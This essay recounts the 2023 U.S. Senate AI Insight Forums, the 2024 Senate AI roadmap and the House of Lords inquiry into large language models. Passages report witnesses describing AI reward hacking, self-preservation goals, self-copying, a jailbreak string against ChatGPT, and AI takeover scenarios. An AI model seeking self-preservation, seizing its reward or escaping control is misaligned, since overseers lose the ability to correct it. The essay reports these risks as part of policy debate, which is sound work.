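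Schumer divided the subject into "transformational" innovation, such as new medicines, and "sustainable" innovation, by which he meant progress in security, accountability and transparency. Nelson objected to the division, telling Miller that all innovation needed to be transformational because "the status quo is not sustainable", and that government could steer investment towards problems such as unequal health care. She had made a similar point about jobs in her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023). She cited a forecast that AI could replace 300 million full-time jobs but might also create or complement jobs and raise the world's output by seven per cent. She thought policy would help determine which of these happened.

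The companies mostly talked about federal money for research. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology noticed that this appealed to Schumer, who seemed to see the forums as leading to an AI version of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories. She turned out to be right. The hosts had just introduced a bill calling for studies of AI in finance and the armed forces and for rewards to people who find flaws in AI systems. Seven more forums followed, and the roadmap later recommended part of that bill.

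### High-impact uses, 1 November

While Kamala Harris was in London arguing that a faulty algorithm could be an existential threat to the person it harmed, Schumer's fourth forum covered AI in housing, banking, hiring and medicine. The speakers included Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots"; Lisa Rice, president of the National Fair Housing Alliance; and representatives of the National Urban League and a large service workers' union. On the industry side were Google, the bank Capital One, the online lender Upstart and Clearview AI, which sells face-recognition software built on photos taken from the web.

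Arvind Narayanan told Miller that some types of AI, "as far as we can tell, don't even work". He gave the example of software that scores job candidates by analysing videos of them. Narayanan wanted to know whether such software worked for anyone before asking the usual question of whether it worked equally well for women or for Black applicants.

The audits for discrimination that civil-rights groups had been asking for can miss hiring software that doesn't work. Suppose the software's scores are no better than a coin toss, and 600 white and 400 Black people apply. About 300 white and 200 Black applicants will pass, which is half of each group, so an audit will find no discrimination. But the employer has bought a useless product, and hundreds of people have lost an interview for no reason. Narayanan proposed making companies disclose evidence that their products work, and considering minimum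 performance standards for the most consequential decisions. Such standards would protect people whom anti-discrimination law does not reach, without requiring anyone to collect data on race.

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, took up much of the two hours. He described how Ukraine had used his software to identify Russian soldiers and police had used it to find child abusers. A union leader replied that employers had used face recognition to watch workers, and others had used it to identify protesters. The campaign group Fight for the Future objected to his invitation, saying there "couldn't be a more egregious example" of a company whose business was incompatible with human rights, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*.

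Sixteen people shared those two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Dominique Harrison, an expert on racial equity in technology, wanted to answer the bankers' account of AI's benefits with evidence about biased lending, but time ran out before she could raise her hand again. When Miller asked Mitchell what else she would have liked to discuss, Mitchell wrote back "EVERYTHING", then singled out consent to the use of data. Few speakers mentioned the order Biden had signed two days before. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University said the order was still too general and that people at the forum were discussing more concrete things.

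### Asking for a p(doom)

The eighth forum, held on the morning of 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) recalled the pause letter and asked whether AI might surpass the smartest humans or help someone create a deadly new pathogen. He wanted to discuss such risks "in concrete and sober terms", without causing panic. He also asked the speakers to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons.

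He then gave each of the 17 speakers thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)". AI researchers use p(doom), half as a joke, for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. The term has no agreed definition, so two people who both say ten per cent may mean different things, such as human extinction this century or a permanent loss of control at any time.

Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a double-digit number but did not think precision was useful. He told Miller that the odds of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) or Russian roulette (about 17 per cent) were "all unacceptably high". Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation, put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical dangers that nobody had shown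 to be real, such as physicists creating a black hole.

Stuart Russell refused to give a p(doom), or probability of disaster from AI, saying the threat was "not a probability, it's a decision problem". Someone might put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent without regulation and two per cent with it. To give a single figure, they would have to assume what Congress will do, which the senators were there to decide. Schumer would have learned more by asking each speaker for both numbers. On their podcast, in *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, Bender and Hanna (2023) objected to the "alarmist fixation" on p(doom) altogether.

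Russell told Miller that several people had said zero, and that this "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest in the matter. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to a discussion of it. Because the meeting was private, nobody outside it can check his count. There was also a financial interest in affirming the risk, since MIRI raises money to study the danger that Bourgon described. Two speakers came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives had signed the extinction statement while selling the technology.

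### The case for strong controls

The forum's written statements, about five pages each, show the disagreement more clearly than the thirty-second answers. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, argued that nobody knows how to make an advanced system reliably follow its developers' intentions. He gave three ways such a system might acquire harmful goals. Someone might deliberately tell it to preserve itself above all else. Its safety training might fail, as when researchers found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question. Or it might learn the wrong lesson from its rewards. Developers cannot write human morality as a formula, so they reward answers they like, and a capable enough system might seize control of the reward.

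Bengio wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to prove them safe before fully training or releasing them, as drug companies must do for medicines. Regulators would have an off-switch that the company could not reverse. A regulator, rather than a chief executive, would decide whether anyone could publish a very powerful model's weights. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, also put the burden of proof on developers, but proposed starting with a few "red lines". A system that copied itself, broke into other computers, revealed classified information or defamed real people would have to come off the market at once. For open models, he wanted every copy to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. This seems unlikely to work, because anyone who can remove a model's safety training can probably remove its shutdown code too.

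Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, went further than either. He conceded that existing systems posed no existential threat, though he said image generators might soon put his wife's graphic design company out of business. But he wrote that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built AI smarter than humans before learning to control it. He therefore wanted an international coalition whose members would not build such systems until scientists broadly agreed that doing so was safe. He wrote that Congress could prepare by licensing the most advanced AI development, keeping a register of AI chips and tightening export controls.

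Bengio and Bourgon both feared loss of control over AI, but they disagreed about what governments should do while the problem remained unsolved. Bengio thought criminals or a rogue system might get hold of dangerous AI despite any law, so he wanted democracies to fund several non-profit laboratories that would build powerful, well-controlled AI. If one system went wrong, the others could help defend against it. Bourgon proposed a coalition whose rules would allow no exceptions for any government or army. Bengio's laboratories would add to the number of systems that might escape if control is as hard as Bourgon believes, but if it is easier, Bourgon's coalition would leave its members without a defence against anyone who cheated.

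### The case against planning for doomsday

Janet Haven runs Data & Society, a research institute that had signed both of the August letters to Biden. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) told senators that they should deal with theoretical future risks by beginning with the ways AI was "harming Americans now", in medicine, policing, benefits and work. She called hypothetical threats "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable". She wrote that politicians who acted to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what the weapons did, and that no comparable evidence existed for AI.

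The claim about falsifiability is too strong. Nobody can test whether AI will end the world, but a laboratory can test whether a model deceives its operators or copies itself, and Haven's own programme of mandatory testing would produce that evidence. She herself cited researchers who learned by testing that AI could help design poisons. One scenario she called a thought experiment was a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but by 2026 models could find and exploit software flaws on a scale that alarmed the White House.

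Her argument about alignment has held up better. Haven pointed out that a system can do exactly what its developers intend and still serve a malign government, or a company that puts profit before society's interests. Bengio agreed with her on this, as the second half of his case was that AI that obeyed its owners could still be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

Casado, the investor from Andreessen Horowitz, called "AI doomerism" one of the greatest risks of the AI era. He complained that people predicted the end of humanity with little or no data, and that this could distract from real problems such as cybersecurity and protecting consumers' data. Haven also warned of distraction, but she wanted legislation, while Casado thought open code made heavy regulation unnecessary. He also feared that China would overtake America if Congress required licenses for AI. The same statement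 contained his false claim about black boxes. Russell and Bourgon both told the same senators that the inner workings of these models remained a mystery.

Andrew Ng tried to put a number on the danger, which few people on either side had done. In a worked example, Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, split an AI takeover that ends in extinction within 100 years into three steps:

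1. one of the world's leading systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (at most 1 in 1,000);
2. no other leading system notices and stops it (at most 1 in 100);
3. it gains the means to kill everyone (at most 1 in 100).

(1/1,000) × (1/100) × (1/100) = 1 in 10,000,000

At that rate, Ng wrote, one would expect AI to cause extinction about once in a billion years. Splitting a vague fear into steps is a good method because it shows where people disagree. But the result depends on the guesses that are multiplied, and Ng called his assumptions debatable. Anyone who gives each step a one in ten chance gets one in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher. The second and third figures must also be the chances given that the earlier steps have happened. A system able to outwit every other AI would probably be better than average at obtaining weapons, so the last step may be much more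 likely than it looks on its own. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster.

Ng proposed that agencies such as NIST and the Department of Energy make such estimates properly, for bias and misinformation as well as catastrophe. He also suggested an early warning sign for biological weapons, reasoning that rich pharmaceutical companies should be able to use AI to produce new cures quickly and cheaply before a terrorist with little money could use it to design a pathogen.

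In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) compared talk of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. It did not, and she thought halting the research would have been wrong. But physicists could answer that fear by pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, and there is no similar record for machines cleverer than people. Omaar did accept that politicians cannot tell which experts are right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, to define artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), devise tests for it, and plan whom to alert if it appeared.

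The speakers also discussed whether large companies were spreading fear to keep out competitors, as Ng and Casado both argued in writing. Participants told Miller that the group quickly rejected the theory. Their rejection is weak evidence against it, since two of the companies under suspicion were present.

### What Schumer said they had agreed

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, ended the forum with four points on which he thought "we can all agree". The first was that AI offered great benefits but posed both immediate and long-term risks. The others were less safe:

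| Schumer's point | What speakers had written |
|---|---|
| Competition among open-source developers could help to make AI safer, if leading developers were more open | Bengio thought that releasing the most capable models could lead to catastrophe, and Russell that open models dramatically increased existing risks |
| Government must enforce guardrails against short-term risks such as bias and against long-term ones | Casado thought that openness made heavy regulation unnecessary, and Ng wanted rules only for applications |
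| Research on alignment is key to reducing existential risk, and the government should make sure it happens | Haven thought that technical alignment left out the question of whose purposes AI serves, and Ng saw no plausible path to extinction |

Schumer offered something to each camp, telling Casado and Ng that openness was useful, Haven that bias needed guardrails, and Bengio that existential risk deserved public money. But he left out the demand that Bengio and Russell had both put first, that developers be required to show a system was safe before releasing it. Bourgon had just told Schumer in writing that extinction was the most likely result of the industry's plans, but Schumer told reporters that the panel had taken a calmer approach than many other experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

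### The roadmap of May 2024

The four senators who hosted the forums published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* on 15 May 2024. Its firmest request was for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI research and innovation, with emergency funding until the normal budget could reach that level. The senators took this figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, not from the forums. In 2021 the commission had recommended that Congress double such spending every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission and spoke at the first and last forums.

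On civil rights, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that existing laws should apply to AI "consistently and effectively", and that regulators needed access to the information required to enforce them. It said committees should look for gaps and fill them "as needed". The senators endorsed a strong federal privacy law and suggested considering a ban on social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour. They were much more hesitant about discrimination. They acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", and encouraged committees to explore how AI might affect some groups differently, "both positively and negatively".

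The senators were also cautious about catastrophe. They mentioned "doomsday scenarios" once, in the introduction, and renamed the eighth forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". But their suggestions on this subject were more specific. They suggested that committees work out when the law should require tests before release, and when an AI system would be so dangerous in an enemy's hands that the government should classify it, as it does the design of nuclear weapons. They also suggested that committees estimate how likely AGI was and how much harm it could do.

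| Proposal at the forums | What the roadmap offered |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove safety before release (Bengio, Russell) | A framework for deciding when to require tests; companies "encouraged" not to release systems that fail industry standards |
| Licences for advanced AI (Bourgon) | Nothing on licences, but a framework for export controls on powerful systems |
| A register of AI chips (Bourgon) | A study of security mechanisms built into chips |
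| Binding rules against present harms (Haven) | A search for gaps in existing law |
| Minimum performance for consequential uses (Narayanan) | Case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, "if necessary" |
| Money for agencies to measure risks (Ng, Bourgon) | Funding for NIST and the AI Safety Institute |
| No restrictions on open models (Casado) | A study of the differences between open and closed release |
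| An institute to detect AGI (Omaar) | A request that committees define AGI |

Proposals to spend money did best, while proposals to compel companies to act became subjects for study. This was true for both sides of the argument about extinction, and neither Haven nor Bengio got the enforceable rules they had each asked for.

### Critics, a shadow report and the senators' defence

Civil rights campaigners were angrier about the senators' roadmap than the people worried about catastrophe were. The ACLU (2024) said that it "sets us on the wrong path" and barely acknowledged risks to civil rights, despite the evidence groups had supplied at the forums. It cited tenant-screening software, which can attach a stranger's criminal or eviction record to an applicant with a similar name, a mistake that harms Black and Latino people most. It also objected that the senators wanted to spend more on military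 and intelligence uses of AI with almost no mandatory safeguards.

Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected 20 responses to the Senate's AI roadmap in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Nelson wrote that a year of closed meetings had produced something "whittled down by compromise" before the legislative bargaining had started. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. Haven called the roadmap a "warmed-over white paper". Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference welcomed it as a "first small step" but thought its enthusiasm for industry overshadowed the harm AI could do.

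Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center liked much of the roadmap but disapproved of what he called provisions for "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", such as the idea of treating some AI like nuclear secrets. Omaar and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, approved of the roadmap's emphasis on innovation. The Chamber was also pleased that it contained no "AI scaremongering" and did not propose a new regulator.

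Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accused the senators of stalling. In their view, Congress already had plenty of evidence and ideas, and the forums had diverted the momentum for regulation into a private process dominated by industry. Their institute and other advocacy groups, including Accountable Tech, soon published a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, setting out what they thought the senators should have written. They wanted enforceable law on issues such as discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and the market power of large technology companies, and they wanted companies to have to show that products were safe before release. Bengio and Russell had asked for the same burden of proof in December, for a different class of system, but neither the closed forums nor the roadmap brought out this shared demand.

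The charge of stalling assumes that Congress would otherwise have acted, which is doubtful. Schumer's party had 51 of the Senate's 100 seats, most bills needed 60 votes, and Republicans controlled the House. Fortune (2023) described the forums as a rare case of bipartisan agreement. A roadmap with binding rules on discrimination would probably have lost the support of Rounds and Young. But the forums gave senators a reason to wait for a year, at a time when public interest in AI was unusually high.

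The senators defended the roadmap as a beginning. Young called it the "most comprehensive and impactful" set of bipartisan recommendations on AI that Congress had ever issued, according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*. In a press release carried by Giant FM, Heinrich said that it "lays out the guardrails necessary" to reduce AI's risks, including protection for workers' jobs and people's data. Heinrich's claim overstates the roadmap, which identifies where guardrails might go but leaves the committees to decide whether to build them. Stimers, Wooten and Serafino (2024), in *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap*, more accurately described it as setting the stage for AI legislation in the Senate.

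### What Congress has passed since

Few of the measures the roadmap endorsed became law. Schumer had named AI in elections as one of his highest priorities, and a Senate committee took up three bills on it the day the roadmap came out. None passed. When that Congress ended in January 2025, it had not approved the emergency money, a general privacy law or the permanent national research facility that the roadmap had endorsed.

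The clearest success is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate pictures of people without their consent, including pictures made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The roadmap had supported considering such a law, and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill a month later. But Cruz credited the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her, which is a more convincing explanation for the bill than one cautious sentence in a 31-page roadmap. The act addresses a present harm that Harris had used as an example in London, but it places no duty on the companies that build the models.

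Werner (2024) noted in an August 2025 update to *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* that Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. States therefore remained free to write the rules the forums had discussed, both for hiring software and for the most powerful models.

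## The House of Lords inquiry into large language models

On 12 September 2023, the day before Schumer's first closed forum, the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, began questioning experts in public on the same dispute. The committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024. It concluded that concerns about existential risk were "exaggerated" and that Rishi Sunak's government had come to take too narrow a view of AI safety. But it also wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models, while Sunak was relying on voluntary ones.

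### Three years and four kinds of risk

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took written evidence from July to September 2023, according to techUK, and read more than 900 pages of it. Its 41 witnesses included company executives, academics, lawyers and a minister. Baroness Stowell, its Conservative chair, said at the first hearing that members wanted to look at "the here and now", according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). They therefore asked what language models might do within three years.

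To compare the dangers, the committee used a scale from the government's National Risk Register, on which a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The committee treated existential risk as a separate category.

| Kind of risk | Examples | The committee's view of the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term security | Phishing, voice cloning, child abuse images, election disinformation | The most immediate danger, with minor to moderate effects (at most 200 deaths) |
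| Societal | Bias in hiring, credit scoring or diagnosis | An existing problem that language models may amplify |
| Catastrophic | An engineered pathogen, autonomous hacking tools, failure of the power or water supply | "Not likely", but possible |
| Existential | Loss of control over systems far more capable than people | "Almost certain" not to happen |

### What the witnesses said

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, told the committee that AI was underhyped. He said the computing power used for a single model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade and might grow by up to another million-fold in the next. He did not want companies "marking their own homework", so he was hiring researchers who could test the companies' models.

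Baroness Harding noticed that Hogarth's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She reminded him that Mary Warnock, whose inquiry led to Britain's law on embryo research, was a philosopher. Hogarth replied that he faced "a sequencing challenge". People at the leading laboratories were warning of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks, so he would deal with national security first. He added that if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing. Hogarth, who had ten researchers, thus agreed with critics of the extinction framing that a small team has to set priorities, but disagreed with them about which issues should come first.

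Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who later signed the unions' letter to Sunak, was more worried about who controlled the technology. He had brought a copy of a Mesopotamian clay tablet recording corn yields, and compared software engineers to the scribes who once held power because few others could write. He saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", and thought relying on large technology companies for security would amount to "autocracy by the back door". He was also annoyed by the claim that government lacked expertise. Hogarth's £100 million was small compared with a public research budget of about £7 billion a year, and Lawrence complained that the public discussion had largely ignored what that budget already funded.

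A week later Stowell asked two computer scientists whether language models posed a limited or an existential risk. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of Cohere, said he did not see "a strong existential risk" that called for a national response like those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Stuart Russell mostly agreed about existing models but called them "a piece of the puzzle", according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 19 September.

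Russell thought the largest missing piece was long-term planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could look 60 or 70 moves ahead. But a robot sends its motors a command every millisecond, so 70 steps cover less than a tenth of a second. People plan at several levels, deciding to attend a committee meeting long before they decide which foot to move first. Russell said that if machines learned to do this, they would be much more useful and much more dangerous. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to prepare. He was more conservative, but could not say with certainty that it would take more than 20.

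On 8 November the committee heard from Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a company set up by Mozilla, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. Nobody asked them about extinction. They discussed how to make open models safe, and Draief repeated Mozilla's case for outside scrutiny, saying that "security through secrecy and obscurity is not the way forward". Solaiman said that models need risk assessments before release, but that some effects, such as those on jobs, appear only once people use a model. Draief warned that if tests became too onerous, only rich companies could afford to pass them.

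The best evidence against Draief's argument came from Adriano Koshiyama, another witness at the same hearing, whose company audits AI systems. Publishing a model lets outsiders find its faults but does not oblige anyone to fix them. Koshiyama said in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that academics had shown for years that open-source face-recognition software was biased by race, gender and age, yet nobody had fixed it and people were still using it.

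### What the committee concluded about risk

The members expected language models to help criminals do what they already do more cheaply. Lyric Jain, whose company tracks disinformation, told them that Russia's Internet Research Agency had spent at least $10 million on its campaign around the 2016 American election, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000. In his company's tests, the models' safeguards stopped only 15 per cent of requests for disinformation.

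On bias, the committee cited "Stochastic Parrots" and recalled the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers. It called for better assessments and guardrails against discrimination.

The committee dismissed the risk of extinction but still worried about catastrophe. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told members that officials knew the warning signs of a pandemic but had none for an AI catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish warning signs as an immediate priority. It thought relying on voluntary promises from a few companies would be "naïve".

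The word "exaggerated" comes from the executive summary. The members were more careful in the relevant chapter, where they wrote that there was a "remote chance" of an existential disaster, and that one was "almost certain" not to happen within three years and "highly likely" not to happen within ten. British intelligence analysts use these phrases with fixed meanings. On their scale, "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent, and a "remote chance" is at most five per cent. By those definitions, "highly likely" not to happen leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an existential disaster within a decade. The committee probably did not mean this, because it also described the chance as remote.

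### Why the members thought attention had become too narrow

The committee traced the government's change of emphasis through its announcements. In April 2023 ministers gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant to build British capability and encourage the use of safe models. In June, Sunak announced the Bletchley summit. In July the government disbanded its AI Council, whose tasks had included promoting the use of AI, and in September it disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute, and officials elsewhere in the department took over its work on adoption. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton University, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

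Most of these changes came after Sunak met the heads of the three leading laboratories and after the extinction statement. This timing is consistent with the warnings having redirected policy, but the committee did not establish what caused the change. McLean told the committee that the government's rhetoric had shifted but its work was still balanced. The spending supports her claim, since ministers committed £1.5 billion to computing facilities during 2023, fifteen times the institute's initial funding.

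The members also wanted different remedies from most critics of the extinction framing. They asked for "a more deliberate focus on near-term risks", but their main complaint was that Britain might miss the economic benefits. They wanted more computing power, support for university start-ups, and perhaps a language model built to the government's own specifications. They reasoned that a country without a strong AI industry would lose the experts it needed for safety work. Draief had made this point, saying that building models and testing them take the same skills. The unions could agree with the committee that Sunak's view of safety was too narrow and still want different policies.

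The committee reported that existential risk might be distracting policymakers from limited but immediate dangers, citing one witness and written evidence from Andreessen Horowitz, an investor with a large financial interest in lighter rules.

### Regulatory capture and open models

The committee judged the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It thought this could happen even without lobbying, if officials who understood little about AI came to depend on a few private experts and absorbed their outlook. It also thought developers of both open and closed models wanted rules that would help their own businesses. To guard against capture, it proposed assigning some officials to attack a policy before ministers adopted it, measuring how new rules affect competition, and publishing proposed technical standards for comment.

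The committee used Hogarth as an example. He had invested in AI companies before he took his unpaid government post, and told the committee that he had reviewed every investment with the department's most senior official and sold some of his stakes. The committee accepted that nothing linked his investments to the change in policy. But the public could not tell exactly what he had done or whether he had finished, so the committee asked that people in such posts confirm this publicly within six months.

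The committee thought a ban on open models would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective", though it saw a credible danger that criminals would misuse the most capable ones. It asked the institute to find ways of tracking models after release and to review which kinds were safe to publish. It also said ministers should make competition an explicit aim of policy without favouring open or closed models.

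### What a three-year forecast can show

The three-year limit helped the committee rank harms by how soon they would arrive, but not decide when to start preparing for the later ones. Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the first hearing that Parliament took 12 years to regulate fertility treatment after the first IVF birth in 1978. If a danger might arrive in ten years and the law takes 12, legislators should begin at once, even if they are sure nothing will happen in the next three. The committee partly allowed for this by asking for warning signs and compulsory tests straight away.

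The three years, counted from publication, end in February 2027. No AI system is known to have caused a disaster in Britain on the scale the committee called catastrophic, let alone an existential one. This is weak evidence about who was right. Suppose you trusted two forecasters equally, and one put the chance of an existential disaster in those three years at zero while the other put it at five per cent. Three years without such a disaster should raise your confidence in the first only from 50 to 51 per cent.

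The committee's forecasts about crime and open models are a better test, and they have held up well. It predicted almost exactly what Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026, a marked rise in attacks by people using AI that were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The committee also expected open models to multiply without overtaking the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the gap at about three months. The committee's worst case for elections, a long dispute over whether the result was valid, did not follow the general election of July 2024.

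The committee's reasons for calm about the longer term have held up less well. In early 2024 it noted research suggesting that no agents existed that could move through the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that such agents now exist. Agents also now complete long software tasks, which shows progress on the kind of planning that Russell said models lacked. The committee had warned that sudden leaps were possible, and Hogarth was right that people were underestimating the technology.

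### The government's reply and the Lords debate

Donelan (2024) answered for the government on 17 April. She agreed that policy should balance innovation with safety and said that it already did. A new register of AI risks would cover catastrophic and immediate dangers, including bias. She turned down a government language model for now. On compulsory tests, she would not "rush to regulate", but accepted that "some binding measures will ultimately be required". She did not say whether she agreed that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated. The institute would continue to test for loss of control, as well as misuse and harm to society.

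The committee can take little credit for most of this. Donelan relied heavily on a policy paper that the government published on 6 February, four days after the committee's report, and officials must have written nearly all of the paper before the report came out.

Stowell (2024) replied on 2 May that she was pleased the two sides agreed about the stakes. She disagreed mainly about copyright, calling the government's work on it "inadequate and deteriorating", according to the committee's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. In a second letter, on 16 May, Donelan (2024) responded to the worry about dependence on outside experts by saying that the government now employed its own. But many of them had come from leading AI companies, so this did not fully address the committee's fear that officials would adopt the industry's outlook.

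The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had come to power. In the debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell said the committee's assessment "looks sound". She still wanted better warning signs of catastrophe and safety tests for the riskiest models, but thought the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities. Lord Knight, a Labour member who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that catastrophe was not imminent. But he told the House that AI "could pose an extinction risk to humanity", relying on warnings from world leaders, scientists and company heads.

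Policy did then move towards opportunity. In January 2025 the government adopted a plan by Matt Clifford, Sunak's former adviser, for much more computing power and a unit to develop British AI capability. Labour had made economic growth its central aim, which explains the plan better than the Lords report does, since no one in the new government had commissioned it. On bias, ministers moved away from the report, dropping the subject from the institute's work a month later. Labour had also promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but companies still submit their models to the institute voluntarily.

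The committee's clearest success was on conflicts of interest. Stowell told the House that the department had published its key senior figures' conflicts, close to what the committee had asked for after questioning Hogarth.
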